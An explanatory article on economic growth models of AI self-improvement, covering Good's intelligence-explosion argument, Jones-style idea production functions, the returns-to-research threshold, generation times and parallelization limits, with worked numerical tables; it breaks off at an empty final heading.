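# Economic models of superintelligence, growth and paradigm change in AI research

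## What the models try to explain

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many who take the prospect seriously expect it to come from a feedback loop in which better AI does more or better AI research, which in turn produces better AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later built a literature on its dangers. Economists mostly took up the subject after 2017. They apply the equations they already used to explain why countries grow richer to work out how strong the loop might be, what could stop it, and whether the rest of the economy would speed up too.

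### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop twice. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard. They then spend many times as much to build the equal of a human baby, and a little more to build a baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, meaning far faster than ever before. He guessed the date as 1978.

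The version that people quote is tighter. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is slightly stricter than superintelligence, which allows a few exceptions. The argument then runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine beats every human at every intellectual activity.
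2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Humans designed this machine. Since it designs better than they do, it can design a better machine than the one they designed, which is itself.
4. The new machine is better at design too, so the step repeats.

Good did not state the repetition in step 4. Ord (2026) does so in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each should be better at AI research than the AI that built it. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He also called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Short quotations often omit this condition, but Vinge includes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

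Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but economists dispute that it is certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or that something other than intelligence may hold the loop back. Suppose every machine does build a better successor, but the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before. Every step of Good's argument would hold and the machines would keep improving, but they would never become more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good's argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and economists have some practice in modelling those quantities.

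In his 1962 essay, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a limit that would leave machines fast and useful but uninspired. He thought such a limit was unlikely.

### Labour, capital and ideas

Growth economists start from a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs. A simple version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology, which stands for all the ideas about how to use the other two. The exponent of one third matches the share of income that goes to the owners of capital in rich countries, which Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put at roughly that figure over the long run.

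If an economy doubles its machines while its workforce stays the same, output rises by 26 percent. A second doubling raises output by another 26 percent but requires twice as many new machines as the first. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that capital has diminishing returns of this kind, and that accumulating more of it cannot by itself keep output per person growing.

Ideas are different because using one does not use it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, reviews the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, and gives one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy, a recipe for dissolving salts and sugar in water that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each new dose needs more salts and sugar but can use the same recipe. Likewise, a firm that wants to double its output can build an identical factory across the street, staff it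 in the same way and use the same blueprints. Doubling capital and labour therefore doubles output, and better blueprints raise it further. In the equation above, doubling ideas as well as capital and labour multiplies output by four.

Jones points out that one extra computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the amount per person, and that stock can grow simply because more people look for new ones.

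In Romer's original model, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a steady percentage for ever, but the evidence is against this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measured both. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity has also fallen in crop yields and medicine. One explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Another is that newcomers have more to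 learn before they can contribute. Consistent with this, inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams.

The finding depends on counting progress in percentages. Going from one thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand counts as one doubling, and so does going from one billion to two billion. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for growth theory, because living standards have grown exponentially. But it means the factor of 41 doesn't measure how clever or hard-working researchers are.

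### Two kinds of elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. If a bakery hires 1 percent more bakers, buys no new ovens, and bakes 0.5 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.5. In a production function like the one above, an input's elasticity is its exponent, so the elasticity for capital is one third.

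The elasticity of substitution is a separate idea that measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. It is zero for left and right shoes, because nobody wants more left shoes than right ones, however cheap left shoes become.

The most important value for the elasticity of substitution is 1, because below it the scarce input limits total output. Suppose an economy gives equal weight to machines and workers, both start at a level of 1, and machines then increase a hundredfold. Output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output less than doubles, and no number of additional machines can raise it above 2.

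Most estimates of this number for capital and labour are below one, according to Trammell and Korinek's survey, which is a further reason why capital has not been able to drive growth alone. Whether AI research has the same problem is disputed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simple example to suggest that it does: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

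### Four kinds of growth

The models distinguish between kinds of fast growth that people loosely call "exponential". The table shows four quantities that start at 2 and reach 4 after two years. They differ only in how the speed of progress depends on the level already reached.

| Kind of growth | Yearly progress is proportional to | Start | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
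| Linear | nothing (it is constant) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Exponential | the level | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8 | 32 |
| Double-exponential | the level times its logarithm | 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Hyperbolic | the square of the level | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | infinite | none |

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a fixed interval, such as every two years. If it grows hyperbolically, it might double in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, with the endless series of intervals adding up to four years. Ord takes this example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers doing the research that makes computers faster, so that each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next.

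A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes one literally, and Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out infinite output. The sensible reading is that the model must fail before that date, because a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. The model may still describe earlier years well.

Double-exponential growth has a growth rate that keeps rising, so it eventually outruns any exponential, yet it stays finite at every date. It is easy to overlook because economists usually write the speed of progress as the level raised to some power r. Growth is then slower than exponential if r is below one, exponential if r equals one, and hyperbolic if r is above one. No value of r gives double-exponential growth, and Ord complains that modellers who use this equation end up treating every rising growth rate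 as a sign of a coming singularity. Explosive growth, in the sense of growth whose rate keeps rising, includes both double-exponential and hyperbolic growth.

At year 3 the four quantities are 5, 5.7, 7.1 and 8. Measurements of AI capability are noisy, so an observer at that date would struggle to tell which curve it was following.

### Where the two subjects met

In growth theory, the supply of researchers limits growth. An economy can reinvest its output to make more machines, but it cannot manufacture people, and because new ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs ever more researchers. American research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. No population grows that fast for long, so most of the increase had to come from moving a larger share of people and money into research, which cannot continue indefinitely.

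An AI that can do research removes the restriction, because a company can then produce research labour from chips and software. Ord counts the AI workforce as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency therefore gets twice as many AI researchers from the same chips, and it can set them to work on improving efficiency again. This is Good's loop expressed in economic variables. Ideas still become harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

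Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote equations for such a loop decades ago, but Trammell and Korinek observe that most of the early models did not specify how AI would fit into a standard model of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived conditions for AI to produce accelerating growth, and to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that centred on computing power.

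### Automation, acceleration and boom

The full automation of AI research, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, and a boom in the whole economy could each happen without the others. People arguing about AI that improves itself often treat them as one event.

Full automation means that AI does all the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider research fully automated once AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A laboratory could meet that threshold and still employ people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

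Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as people and chips, do not grow. Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. If machines do all their own research but their successive gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, progress slows towards a stop. And because the definition holds human labour constant rather than at zero, a laboratory with an unchanging staff of a thousand could meet it if better AI raised the staff's output steeply enough. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity at a finite date, whereas Ord uses it more broadly for rapidly escalating capabilities, with or without a singularity.

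In an economic boom, total output grows much faster than before. In rich countries, technology has raised output per person by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. AI progress could accelerate sharply without changing that rate much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms and at other work that a computer can quickly check, such as much of mathematics and programming. In this scenario, AI improves far less at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy.

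In a later survey, also titled *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that machines able to replace workers in production, including the production of more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if humans still did all the research. In their models, automating research alone would speed up such a transformation but might not be enough to start one.

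## When AI research by AI accelerates without limit

In economists' models, the research feedback loop keeps speeding up or slows down depending on how much researchers duplicate each other's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The parameters for both come from an equation that Charles Jones wrote with human researchers in mind.

### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the progress already made. Several recent models of AI research start from the one in Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

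dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers work on the same problem or lose time coordinating, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

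β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ × L^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff, each doubling of technology therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles. A positive β doesn't mean that old discoveries are useless to new research. As long as β is below 1, a higher level of technology still lets the same staff take bigger steps, but the steps don't grow in proportion to the level. When β is above 1, the steps themselves get smaller.

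Romer's original model corresponds to a β of zero, so more researchers make growth permanently faster. Jones rejected this in a 1995 paper because the record of industrialised economies shows no such effect. In the amended model, long-run growth depends on population growth, because the growth rate can only stay constant if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If λ is 1 and β is 2, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year supports technological growth of 2 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still advances, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

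That calculation multiplies the growth of the workforce by λ/β, which is one half in the example. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the work of improving AI software. A becomes algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computation an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance. Let C be the stock of chips, which stays fixed. The AI workforce, as before, is chips multiplied by efficiency:

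L = C × A

Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a percentage growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

A doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one, the growth rate rises with every doubling. Because the chips are fixed, this self-sustaining acceleration is a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better software alone. If λ equals β, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls with every doubling.

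Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on the value of λ/β. In this model, AI's ability to do research gives only the equation for the workforce. An explosion also requires λ/β to be above one, and that has to be established from evidence about research because it can't be deduced from what the machines can do.

Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition in elasticities. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, the effect of past discoveries on new ones changes progress by (1 − β) percent, and the larger AI workforce adds a further λ percent. Progress accelerates only if these effects total more than 1 percent. With human researchers, the second effect is missing, so the total is below 1 percent whenever ideas get harder to find.

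If λ is 1, a laboratory with twice as many chips completes each doubling of efficiency in half the time. Doubling the chips once cannot make fading progress accelerate, but a stock of chips that keeps growing can stop it from fading. If λ is 1, β is 1.5 and the stock grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency growth settles at 20 percent a year. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, therefore describes the assumption of fixed chips as conservative.

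### Two cases with numbers

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each doubling in months for three values of β.

| Doubling | Workforce afterwards | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times the start | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
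| 3rd | 8 times | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 16 times | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 32 times | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 0.5 | 12 | 272 |
| Time for all ten | | 40 | 120 | 898 |

With a β of 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time of 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The model has a finite-time singularity at that date. The first ten doublings take just under 40 months, and the infinitely many that remain all occur within the next six weeks.

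With a β of 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 75 years. Progress never stops, but Ord points out that this is a by-product of the equation, in which diminishing returns can keep slowing progress but can't produce a ceiling.

Human researchers would face the same slowdown even if ideas were much easier to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of human researchers is fixed, each doubling also takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If AI does the research instead, growth becomes explosive, even though ideas are just as hard to find. But if duplicated work lowers λ from 1 to 0.4, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last, and there is no explosion.

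The threshold at λ/β = 1 is mathematically sharp but would be hard to notice in a laboratory. With λ at 1 and β at 0.9, the singularity is about 15 years away, and the first ten doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 years. With β at 1.1, there is no singularity, and the same gain takes 14 years. For predicting how fast AI will improve over the next few years, how far λ/β is from one and how long the first doubling takes matter at least as much as whether λ/β is above or below one.

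### A warning about the letter r

The symbol r stands for two different quantities in this literature. Ord's r is the exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β once AI does the research. Epoch AI's r is the returns to research, λ/β. Both pass one at the same moment, so a reader who confuses them will usually still be right about whether progress accelerates, but wrong about how much.

In the explosive case above, the exponent is 1.5 and the returns to research are 2. The gap between the two measures widens at higher values. If λ is 1, returns to research of 3 imply that each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. An exponent of 3 implies that each doubling takes only 25 percent as long as the last. If λ is 1, an exponent that high would also require ideas to get easier to find.

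### From theory to forecasts

In economics, the result goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). Charles Jones, who wrote the 1995 equation, was a coauthor. The paper divides research into tasks that machines could take over. Once machines perform every task, capital replaces researchers in the idea production function, and an economy can build more capital out of its own output. Growth then ends in a singularity if β is below one. This matches the condition derived above with λ equal to 1, because the paper's model has no duplicated effort.

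Aghion and colleagues also wrote an equation for Good's scenario, in which an AI works on improving itself. They separated the AI's ability at cognitive tasks from productivity at physical ones, so intelligence could explode in the model without output exploding too. This explosion also requires an exponent above one, and they gave reasons to doubt that the exponent would be that high.

Estimates of β based on human research could be too high for AI. An AI that can absorb far more of what is already known might escape the growing burden of learning that slows human newcomers. It would still run short of easy discoveries, since, as Aghion and colleagues remark, better fishermen do not change "what is in the pond". Data on human research reflect both the burden of learning and the shortage of easy discoveries, so the size of any overestimate depends on how much of the difficulty lies in human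 learning.

Aghion and colleagues did not try to predict when any of this might happen. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the theory into a forecasting model. Its unit is effective compute, the amount of physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software, so doubling software quality counts the same as doubling computation. With this unit, Davidson could measure historical progress in A and fitted equations of Jones's type to software and chips separately. The estimated returns were roughly 1.25 for software, based on data that Davidson called massively uncertain.

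In Davidson's model, progress speeds up well before AI can do everything. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so research output at least doubles. If the AI workforce is very large, output might rise as much as eightfold before the tasks left to people limit it.

Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. The median time between these two points across the simulations was about three years. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress alone would then keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had risen by several orders of magnitude. The main doubts were that software might by then be much harder to improve, and that progress might have to wait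 for experiments and long training runs.

This simulation changes so many things at once that it's difficult to see how much the software loop contributes. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson isolated the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which holds the stock of chips fixed once AI can do all AI research. An explosion under these conditions would need no new chips, so it would avoid the objection, often raised by sceptics, that designing and manufacturing better chips takes too long.

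Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they instead need 3 papers and then 4.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold, because the number of systems writing them grows exactly twofold. In Jones's equation, with λ at 1, β is about 1.58 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

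Eth and Davidson also distinguished the acceleration from a jump in speed that would come before it. Training a leading AI system takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips used for training can then run a great many copies. They estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that this many copies might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But the early systems might be much less productive than the same number of experts. If each needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them do the work of only a few thousand experts.

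The jump does not depend on λ/β, the returns to research, being above one, so progress could still be fast for a while even if it eventually slows. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about 30-fold in less than a year. With returns of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and would keep getting shorter.

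No explosion of this kind could last, because even perfect software can get only a limited amount of work out of a fixed stock of chips. As software approaches that limit, the returns to research must fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human level. They argue that humans are merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and presumably not the most intelligent possible. But they also think returns might be lower than the historical record suggests, because past researchers kept getting more computing power and could make the easy discoveries at each new scale. With the chips fixed, there would be no new scales. After allowing for this and for the need to run experiments, they estimate the returns at between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

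Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds two feedback loops to the one through software: AI could design better chips, and AI with robots could build more of them. The returns from the loops add up, so software and chip design with returns of 0.6 each would together sustain acceleration, though neither would on its own. The note puts the probability of acceleration at about 50 percent through software alone and about 90 percent through all three loops. These estimates are the researchers' judgements and leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

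All these forecasts assume that equal percentage increases in research effort keep producing equal percentage improvements. Eth and Davidson defend this by pointing to technologies such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell for several decades by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They concede that the evidence is mostly indirect and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. The evidence also comes from industries whose workforce grew over decades. In the explosive case in the table, the research workforce grows a thousandfold in little more than three years, and nobody has data on research under those conditions.

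### An explosion of labour

In the equation L = C × A, greater efficiency increases the number of workers but not their intelligence. After ten doublings of efficiency, a laboratory whose chips could initially run 10,000 AI researchers could run about 10 million, each with the same abilities as before. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and says that economists have yet to model an intelligence explosion. Such a workforce might well invent superintelligence, but its size alone doesn't amount to superintelligence.

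Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was a better use of their time. Eth and Davidson try to include such gains by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it requires knowing how many extra workers a given gain in intelligence is worth, which the equation doesn't specify.

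The size of the workforce depends on how much computation it takes to run an AI system, but much of the available data on efficiency measures how much it takes to train one. Epoch AI cautions that its figures for image recognition measure training efficiency, so they don't exactly match the quantity in the model. Gains in training efficiency still matter because laboratories can use them to build larger and more capable systems, but they don't translate one for one into extra researchers.

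The workforce equation also assumes that every discovery enlarges the workforce immediately. A real laboratory may first have to train a new system that uses the discovery, which can take months for the most powerful systems.

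## How long each round of improvement takes

In the model of the previous section, growth ends in a finite-time singularity if the returns to research exceed one. Ord shows that this result depends on two simplifications. The equation makes progress proportional to a power of the level already reached, and it leaves out the time between finding an improvement and putting a better AI to work. If either changes, the growth rate can keep rising forever without the level becoming infinite in finite time.

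### Rising growth without a singularity

Let f(A) be the speed of progress when technology has reached level A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these small gains gives the time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to a higher level A₁:

t = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A₁

The model has a singularity if t, the time needed to reach A₁, stays below some fixed limit however high A₁ is. If f(A) = A², going from 1 to A₁ takes 1 − 1/A₁ units of time, which is always less than 1. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the same climb takes log A₁ units of time, which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.

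The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. Growing from A₀ to A₁ now takes log(log A₁) − log(log A₀), which rises extremely slowly with A₁ but has no upper limit. This produces the double-exponential growth in the first section's table, where the first four doublings take about 24, 14, 10 and 8 months, compared with 24, 12, 6 and 3 for hyperbolic growth. After 20 years the double-exponential quantity would have 309 digits but still be finite.

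Ord suggests how AI research might follow this rule. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because having more colleagues to learn from helps a little, then total progress is proportional to A log A. But only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth below that range, and progress proportional to A × (log A)² is already enough for a singularity.

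The integral runs over every level up to infinity, including levels nobody has reached, so measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a singularity lies ahead. If AI improved by 10 percent one month and 20 percent the next, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity.

### Generation time

Ord calls the time for one cycle of the research feedback loop the "generation time", a term biologists use for populations and physicists use for nuclear chain reactions.

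The table compares two imaginary laboratories. Laboratory A takes six months to build each model. Its first model is twice as good as what came before, and the next four improve on their predecessors by factors of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Laboratory B adds only one unit of ability with each model, but each model takes half as long to build as the last.

| Model | A: month finished | A: level | B: month finished | B: level |
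|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 128 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 32,768 | 11.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 2.1 billion | 11.6 | 6 |

Laboratory A never reaches a singularity. By any given date it has finished a finite number of models, and each model's level is a finite multiple of the last, so its level is still finite. Larger gains or a shorter generation time would not change this, as long as the generation time had some minimum above zero. Laboratory B's gains never grow, but it finishes infinitely many models by month 12 and passes every finite level along the way.

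Ord's general result is that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. Laboratory A doesn't meet this condition, because each of its models takes six months. But its ability doubles once in the first six months, twice in the next six and four times in the six after that, so its average doubling time halves with every model, as in Solomonoff's example. An observer who recorded only doubling times would wrongly conclude that a singularity was near.

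The condition is mathematically exact but of little use for predicting the near future. Suppose the first generation takes a month and the nth takes 1/n months. The total time grows without bound, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 months instead, the total is a little over eight years, and a singularity occurs then. But the first million generations take about 14 months in both cases, and no real technology will go through a million generations without reaching some other limit.

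A fixed delay has the same effect in a continuous model. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a constant lag to the equation from the previous section, so that better software takes time to enlarge the research workforce. They proved that any lag, however short, turns the singularity into double-exponential growth. With returns to research of 1.39 and a lag of three months, the number of doublings achieved would itself double about every six months in the long run.

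Li and colleagues also model ideas as arriving at random instead of in a smooth stream. Without a lag, a singularity still occurs if returns exceed one, but its date is random. Even for an observer who knew every parameter, uncertainty about the date would shrink only in proportion to the time left.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. If they reach a minimum while each generation still improves AI by a constant percentage, an explosion has four phases. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles at a faster exponential rate when the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally slows as AI nears a ceiling on its ability. Even with a minimum generation time, growth could be very fast. For example, a laboratory that doubled its AI's ability every month would improve it about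 4,000-fold in a year.

### What sets the generation time today

A round of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The shortest rounds don't determine the overall pace for long, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better. An agent that repeatedly redesigned its own tools would probably soon run out of improvements unless someone also improved the underlying model.

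Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) classifies intelligence explosions by which of these loops they need. The table gives its rough estimates. Each kind of explosion includes the loops of the kinds listed above it. The last column shows how much effective compute could increase before reaching physical limits. The probabilities for software alone and for all three loops are repeated from the previous section.

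| Kind of explosion | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Also the design of chips and of the machines that make them | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | Also the building of chips and factories | Building chip factories: years | 90% | 10²³-fold |

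The explosions most likely to accelerate are therefore the slowest to start. If software improvements alone are too weak to drive an explosion, AI might improve at about its 2020–2024 pace for some time and accelerate only as AI and robots expand the chip industry. Forethought also considers a scenario in which a software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain and a slower explosion through chips follows later. In its fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then finds ways to design and build chips much faster.

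Forethought puts the theoretical maximum rate of improvement at about one doubling of effective compute per day, roughly 100 times the pace of the mid-2020s. For software, it argues that developers can already make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. For chip production, it points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast factories could copy themselves.

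### Shorter training runs

Laboratories can partly choose how long a training run lasts. Epoch AI has used trends in hardware and software to estimate the longest run worth doing. If methods are improving quickly, a laboratory that starts later can overtake one that started earlier with worse methods. In the simplest case, efficiency grows at a steady rate g, each run keeps the methods it began with, and the laboratory wants the best possible model by a given date. The best run length is then 1/g, which is about six and a half months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and about 20 days if progress is ten times faster.

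A laboratory that uses a gain in efficiency to shorten a training run can't also use it to train a better model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade-off slows acceleration. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the laboratory must also halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one more doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most. If a single doubling of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two.

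The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly. Forethought simulated a laboratory that has just spent 100 days training the first AI able to do all AI research, and whose software at first doubles about every 35 days. In the simulation, software reaches infinity after five months if the laboratory never needs to retrain, and after 16 months if it devotes half its chips to continual retraining. The 16 months fall to ten if the initial training run takes 30 days instead of 100. The simpler calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes laboratories will already have shortened their training runs by the time progress is this fast.

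The simulation still produces a singularity because the effective length of retraining can fall without limit. Ord's minimum generation time would prevent the singularity, though the earlier months might look much the same. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model, could also make progress faster than in the simulation. Forethought considers an explosion that finishes in under ten months unlikely unless such improvements are large or training runs have already become much shorter.

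### How many researchers can work at once

Faster training does not help if the research itself has to proceed in sequence. Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that a laboratory could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. Even if λ is only 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then use the results to find more.

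Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. Better tools raise the ceiling. A good simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets a project use more chips. At any moment, effective research effort equals the number of available researchers or the ceiling, whichever is smaller.

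In the explosive case from the previous section, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months and the singularity came after 41 months. Now suppose that the ceiling applies from the start.

- If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the ceiling, it keeps up with the AI workforce and nothing changes.
- If it raises the ceiling by 68 percent, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the singularity comes after about 75 months.
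- If it raises the ceiling by 41 percent, every doubling takes 12 months and progress no longer accelerates.
- If the ceiling never rises, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, exactly as with a fixed staff of humans.

Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough for the supply of researchers to be the main constraint. That makes the ceiling hard to estimate from historical data, because it has rarely limited progress. The model still rules out an explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown. Faster improvement would be enough for an explosion in the usual models, but not necessarily in this one.

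AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the original knew and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling substantially, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

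Nobody has yet measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving AI agent teams of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. The ceiling would be the team size at which extra agents stopped helping, and repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise it.

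### Two forecasts

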